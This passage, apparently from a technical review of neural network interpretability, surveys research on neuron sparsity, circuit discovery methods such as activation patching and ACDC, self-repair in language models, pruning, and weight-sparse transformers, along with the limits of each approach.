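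The rise in loss may still matter. In the much smaller transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to cutting the training compute by nearly three quarters. Models differ, but a rise of a few per cent can mean losing a good deal of what a model has learned.

The result also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the experts that Tigges and colleagues tested. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest. Anyone who wants to understand the computation behind one token has to read all of those neurons, so sparsity in percentage terms helps less than it seems to.

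Tigges and colleagues tested whether a neuron's firings belong together by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This is a better test than whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike to a reader, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. It can also find exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

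Their written descriptions let a language model distinguish passages where a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because knowing the general topic would often be enough. Simulating the activations is harder. When they ablated a neuron and substituted simulated strong activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always its activation multiplied by the same output vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the prediction. Its automatic description does not mention this effect.

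Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't include neurons that contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Huang and colleagues had earlier run into the same difficulty when they swapped single neurons in GPT-2 XL. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a computation can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

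In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used readable neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the field's overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports two of his reasons: the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The companion paper partly answers the first objection because modes depend on measured connections, but someone must still decide how similar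 two sets of connections have to be.

Nanda also worries about completeness, and neither text resolves this concern. According to Hindustan Times, he suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron, such as one for socks. A correct description of each neuron would not reveal this. Cammarata argues that explanations constrain one another as more of the network is mapped, which is plausible but requires a far larger map than any yet made. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

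The choice of test text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate bad behaviour in situations unlike the training data. An average loss over ordinary text gives almost no weight to such situations, so a rare mode that matters only there would go unnoticed.

### Neurons compared with learned features

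Even if most neurons are readable, other units may be easier to interpret. In a 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Julien Colin and colleagues ran three experiments with 560 participants to compare the neurons of an image network with features learned from whole layers. People found the learned features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and those features also contributed more to the network's decisions. These results count against neurons as the best unit for people to study. They don't show that the network has too few neurons for its features, because a better set of directions would also exist in a layer that had enough neurons but spread each feature across several of them.

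Results from language models are more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) matched the features of transcoders, which are readable substitutes for MLP layers, with the nearest neurons and concluded that many of the features were effectively single neurons. For those features, at least, training a transcoder had not separated anything that the network had mixed together.

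Other features have no such neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* cites earlier evidence that a model can represent a pair of adjacent words by a small group of neurons firing together. It suggests that a polysemantic neuron's strong activations fall into clusters, each identifiable by the few other neurons active at the same time. That would be mild superposition, in which a neuron's meaning on a given input depends on which other neurons are active, but a researcher can still work it out by looking at a few of them.

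## Finding subnetworks in a trained network

A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out an identifiable task. For the claim to hold, the circuit must be sufficient, meaning that it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated. Each of its parts must also be needed, meaning that removing it makes the result worse, and must play the role that the researchers give it. In the exclusive-or network, the path through h2 is needed on the input (1, 1), where its role is to subtract 2, but it isn't sufficient because it can't compute exclusive-or without the path through h1.

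### Curves in an image classifier

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found one of the earliest well-studied circuits in the image classifier Inception V1. An early layer contains neurons that fire on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The layer before it contains cruder curve detectors. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each cruder detector to each detector in the next layer, with one weight for each relative position.

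When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve with that orientation, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore fires most when the early one fires at every point along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron through negative weights. The pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

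A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, tested what one of these neurons responds to. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the neuron's activations. Strong activations nearly always came from curves at the expected orientation, but weak activations were far more common and had more varied causes. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity, weighted by activation size. Some of the remainder was labelling error, because Cammarata had missed faint curves in several images labelled "unrelated".

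In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from Inception V1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but weaker evidence that Inception V1 uses nothing else, and Olah and colleagues say that they do not understand many of the smaller weights. The original list of curve-detecting neurons also had gaps at some orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that fill them.

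### Activation patching on one prompt

Reading weights is harder in a transformer because attention connects different tokens in each text. Researchers mostly find transformer circuits by activation patching, which replaces an activation on one input with its value on another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

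Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before softmax. A basic patching experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save every head's output.
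3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final word with the saved output. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one.

The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but repeats no name, so it removes the information that identifies the answer. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2, the head's output accounted for 1.5 of the difference on this prompt. Researchers average the result over many pairs of prompts, but patching can still mislead by activating pathways that the model does not normally use.

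This experiment measures a head's total effect, including any effect through later heads. To isolate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which passes the changed value to one chosen destination while holding all the other heads at their original outputs. They worked backwards from the model's output, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on.

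### The indirect-object circuit

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the roles refer to the example about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
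| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copied information to detect the repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
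| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the right name's score when the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support the roles assigned to the heads. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed a name's representation through the weights that determine what each head writes, and then through the unembedding. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

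They also investigated what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself or the position where that name first appeared. They patched in outputs from sentences that changed one signal or both, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The larger coefficient on P means these heads work mainly by passing a pointer to a position in the sentence.

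The whole model has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original. They left the MLP layers running, so this result does not show that the circuit's 26 heads are enough by themselves. The model fails at the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed, and the circuit does not explain what they do.

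Every head passed the test of being needed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Testing whether the circuit had left anything out was harder. If a model contained two identical circuits that could each produce the answer, either one would get a perfect score for sufficiency, but describing only that one would miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the results. These were close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found a gap as large as 3.09, so the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

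Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Someone relying on ablation alone could have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Choosing the circuit with the best sufficiency score would therefore have left out heads that matter.

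Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

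### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

ACDC starts at the output and tests each incoming edge by replacing the value that passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions have moved. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. It repeats the test at earlier nodes until it has tried every edge.

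One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. ACDC also recovered all five types of component in the circuit found by hand.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two small transformers built to run known programs, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zero, but did poorly with values from corrupted inputs. It also tended to miss the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Removing them raises the logit difference, so a search that rewards a high logit difference tends to discard them. ACDC can also miss redundant edges, because if either of two edges is sufficient alone, it discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. The manual circuits are an imperfect standard too,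 since the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges or missed important ones.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the corrupted prompt, and m is the logit difference. This is gradient attribution with the corrupted value in place of zero, and it fails in the same way when the slope changes between a and a′. A more accurate version uses integrated gradients, averaging the slope over several steps between the two prompts.

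Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common benchmark of four tasks. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If the logit difference is 3 for the whole model, −1 with everything patched and 2 for the circuit, then f = 3/4. A circuit that omits negative heads can score above 1, so one of the benchmark's two measures is the average distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes. Zero is best.

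| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

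Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, although it measures what the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this was because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Methods that keep or drop whole nodes did poorly because they must keep or drop all of a node's outgoing edges together.

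These scores are averages that give equal weight to every circuit size, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges make up four fifths of the range. A method can therefore score well even if its small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read, are poor. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They scored how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28.

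Later entrants improved on the baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) names two particularly effective strategies: combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable contributions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that working out the role of each component, once it has been found, still largely requires human analysis.

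### Circuits of learned features

Heads and MLP layers are large units that may do several things at once. A circuit can instead consist of smaller units, such as the weight pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues study or features learned by a second network. One such network, a transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because a transcoder approximates the computation between two points in the model, rather than reconstructing activations at one point as a sparse autoencoder does, researchers can follow one feature's effect on another.

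In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they kept the attention shares from the original model and added an error term wherever a transcoder's output differed from the output of the MLP layer it replaced. The replacement then gives the same answer as the original on that prompt, and each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the answer.

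In their best-known example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, while features for "capital" lead to features that promote naming a capital city. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The model therefore identified the state in an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore better than the typical result, and an auditor who needs to explain one particular prompt would probably not get a satisfying explanation.

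The error terms are one reason. Suppose that an MLP layer adds 10 to the score for "Austin" and the transcoder's features account for 7. The error term supplies the other 3, so the total is right, but the graph doesn't show how the model computed that 3. An important step could be inside the error term, and the graph could be short and tidy because the transcoder missed it. The graph also can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas", because the attention shares are held fixed. Researchers therefore have to test a graph by changing the features in the original model.

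### Circuits of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which avoids the transcoder and its error terms. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", including when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

Arora and colleagues found that about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. They ablated the other neurons to test whether the circuit was sufficient, and ablated the circuit to test whether the rest of the model could do the task without it. The attention heads kept running throughout, so these circuits are not complete mechanisms.

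Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because they measured neurons using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which goes into the residual stream, where no coordinate has a special status. Using the activations of the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. It treats attention shares and certain other non-linear steps as constants when it computes slopes, and it needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients tested needed ten.

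Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example. Their method found 257 neurons with high attribution, and they chose 23 of them with meaningful descriptions. Those 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", naming a capital and naming Austin. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, so that group's role remains unproven.

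Changing the activation of just one neuron in the group for naming a capital could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. By contrast, single-neuron swaps failed in GPT-2 XL, though the researchers in the capitals experiment had first searched for a neuron with high attribution.

The match between the two models is good evidence that the intermediate step is real and not a product of the transcoder. But people chose the 23 neurons and set aside 12 others by hand, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement sentences also follow a few fixed templates, so the same 100 neurons might not control agreement in ordinary prose.

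### Dividing a whole network into modules

A circuit explains how a network performs one task, while modular partitioning sorts all the neurons into groups and tries to explain the whole network as a set of cooperating parts. Räuker and colleagues describe two ways to form these groups. Daniel Filan and colleagues, among others, group neurons by their weights, without running the network on any data. Other researchers group neurons by how their activity relates to inputs or outputs. Shlomi Hod and colleagues developed a statistical procedure that estimates how interpretable such groups are by comparing them with random groups, so that no person has to inspect them.

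A common way to group neurons by their weights is to look for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. For each group, the algorithm divides the total size of the weights that leave the group by the total size of all the weights attached to its members. It tries to make the sum of these ratios small.

Dividing a network where its connections are weakest may not separate its functions. In the exclusive-or network, the best division into two groups puts both inputs with h1 and puts h2 with the output. Weights with a total size of 3 cross between the groups, and each group has a total of 7 attached, so the sum is 3/7 + 3/7, or about 0.86. But neither group corresponds to a path with a clear function, because the paths through h1 and h2 share both inputs and the output.

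Räuker and colleagues judged in 2022 that partitioning had had very limited success in dividing networks into parts that explain the whole. One likely reason is that most algorithms put each neuron in exactly one group, while networks reuse parts. For example, the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit also continue repeated sequences in other texts. Circuits avoid this problem because they can overlap. But Räuker and colleagues were cautious about circuits too, because most successes at the time involved toy models and took intensive work by experts.

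Ordinary training also does little to keep a network's parts separate, so there may be no clean division for an algorithm to find. Räuker and colleagues suggest combining partitioning with training methods that encourage modules to form.

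## Unneeded parts, and networks trained to be sparse or modular

A weight, neuron or attention head is frivolous if engineers can remove it, or merge it with others, with little effect on the output. Researchers may waste effort explaining what frivolous parts do. They may also confuse them with important parts that have a backup, since removing just one part of either kind barely changes the output. Some developers respond by training networks with few connections or with separate modules, to make them easier to interpret.

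### Prunable and redundant neurons

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of frivolous neuron. A neuron is prunable if removing it leaves the output nearly unchanged. It is redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of other activations in the same layer, so an engineer can delete it after adjusting the other neurons' outgoing weights.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3, to the exclusive-or network. The network still gives the right answers in every row below.

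| h3 | Weight from h2 to output | Weight from h3 to output | h3 is prunable | h3 is redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of h2 | −2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of h2 | 8 | −10 | No | Yes |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | −2 | 0 | Yes | No |

In the second row, deleting h3 changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 10, so ablation alone would not show that h3 is removable. But h2 and h3 always have the same activation, so an engineer can safely delete h3 by also changing the weight from h2 to −2.

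Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. To measure prunability, they ablated random sets of neurons and counted how many they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To measure redundancy, they counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. In nearly all their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of frivolous neurons, meaning prunable or redundant ones. Changing only the random starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant neurons, so a researcher who looks for just one kind may miss much of the excess. They also compared images synthesized for neurons in wide and narrow networks, using smoothness as a rough measure of readability, and found that the narrow networks' images were not consistently smoother.

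The fraction of a network that engineers can remove varies a lot. Räuker and colleagues report that pruning can sometimes cut the number of weights almost a hundredfold with little or no loss in performance. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned the image transformer DeiT-III and then retrained the remaining weights. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original with 70% of the weights removed, but fell by about twenty points with 90% removed. Engineers can also remove whole neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, trained a face classifier with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and found that it tolerated the loss of almost half its feature maps.

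### When either of two neurons is enough

Suppose that neurons A and B can each produce the right output alone. Ablating either one changes nothing, because the other still works, but ablating both breaks the network. Someone who tests one neuron at a time would conclude that neither is needed and might delete both.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a neuron's contribution over every possible set of other working neurons:

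φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of neurons and S is a set of neurons that doesn't include i. V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In the example, let V be 1 when the output is right and 0 otherwise. Adding A to the empty set raises V from 0 to 1, and adding A when B is already working raises it by 0. So

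φ_A = (1/2) · (1 + 0) = 1/2

and B gets the other half. But suppose instead that the output needs A and B together. Adding A to the empty set now contributes 0, and adding A to B contributes 1, so each neuron again gets a half. Shapley values show that both neurons matter in both cases, but they don't show whether the neurons are substitutes or partners. An engineer still needs the single ablations for that.

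The exact formula is infeasible to compute for a real network because the number of sets doubles with each added neuron. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for the 17,216 feature maps of the image classifier Inception-v3. They removed feature maps one after another in random order, replacing each with its average, and recorded how much each removal reduced the network's performance. They stopped each run once the network no longer worked, then did more runs for the feature maps whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

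Removing the ten highest-scoring feature maps lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 at random had no effect. Importance is therefore very uneven in this network, and most neurons seem to matter little.

Because V can be any measure of performance, the method can also guide repairs. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classified faces by gender and removed the feature maps that contributed most to its errors on a demographically balanced set of photographs. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. They also removed the 16 feature maps of Inception-v3 that adversarial attacks relied on most. The attacks' success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which feature maps were missing could still design a new attack.

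### Compensation in language models

When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. Later work found similar compensation in larger models and on ordinary text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training caused such backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

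Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured compensation as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

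Possibly 30% of the repair happens without any backup, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head that agrees with the others makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger. If these contributions grow by 2% and the score is 15, this adds 0.3, enough to hide the removal of a head with a modest effect.

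Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that backups switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no distinction between true and false) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

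E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the normal model, which opposes the right answer, and 0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two states might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the same rule produced both contributions.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at two others fairly well. This is decent evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a short range. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in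 the earlier work.

Both kinds of response may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair in GPT-2 XL into three parts: the rescaling, the relaxation of heads that suppress the leading answer, and the changes in all other heads and MLP layers. With ten heads ablated, the third part accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair.

Researchers can look for backups by ablating the main heads first and then testing the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. It measured how well each method ranked the backups above the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60, and ablation after removing the three name movers scored 0.94. However, researchers must already know which heads to remove first.

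### Removing connections to make networks readable

If most weights are unnecessary, researchers can remove them and study what remains. The mildest version changes only the final layer, which in an image classifier usually computes each class's score from hundreds or thousands of neurons. In 2021, Eric Wong and colleagues trained this layer to use only a few neurons per class, so that a person could inspect them. Räuker and colleagues cite this work as showing how sparsity, combined with methods for explaining neurons, can help people edit a model. Ghorbani and Zou found that one of the most important feature maps for "dumbbell" in Inception-v3 responded to people with visible arms. With a short list of neurons for each class, a person could spot such a shortcut and set its weight to zero, although the earlier layers would remain as hard to follow as before.

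Pruning the whole network has been less helpful. According to Räuker and colleagues, one study dissected pruned networks and found their neurons no more interpretable, although another found that compressing a network by removing neurons improved interpretability.

Zhang also compared whole circuits in the original and pruned versions of DeiT-III. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. A node is roughly one neuron, one coordinate or one part of an attention head. Pruning made the weights divide more cleanly into groups, but the pruned models' circuits contained slightly more nodes than the original's, which already averaged about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 nodes (15%). The pruned models' circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

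As a control, Zhang retrained a copy of the model in the same way without pruning it. Retraining alone changed the measures of single neurons about as much as pruning did. Studies without this control may therefore credit pruning with changes that come from the extra training.

### Training transformers with few weights

Pruning removes weights after a network has learned a solution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead removed weights during training. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share of weights kept fell gradually from 100% to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread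 a concept over many neurons.

They then tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. They replaced the removed nodes with their average activations. At any given loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

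In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

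Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long nested lists cause this error in the full model, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task.

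Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes its predictions worse, though a wider model can make up some of the difference. The team had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and more complex tasks still involved nodes with several roles. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

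To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well. The results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from a four-layer model.

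### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

The masks used to find these circuits can also create them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same sentence about a girl. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The proper task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

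The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one circuit, a node that fired on male names in the full model fired on female names after pruning, with the opposite sign. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people differed in gender. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second person's gender. This rule gives the right answers on those sentences but the wrong ones when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it could not have been using that rule.

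Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages and also checked their explanations on the full model, so the successful prediction about long lists is still good evidence. For the other 17 tasks, the only evidence of understanding is circuit size, which now looks weak. In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended removing the unwanted nodes in the most damaging combinations, a strict test that Bushnaq and colleagues already apply to pieces of weight matrices.

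In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They ablate one weight, collect the passages where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short program that picks out such passages. The program passes if restoring the weight only where the program indicates it matters undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%. The next table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights whose programs reliably passed on new text.

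| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | None | 0.4% |

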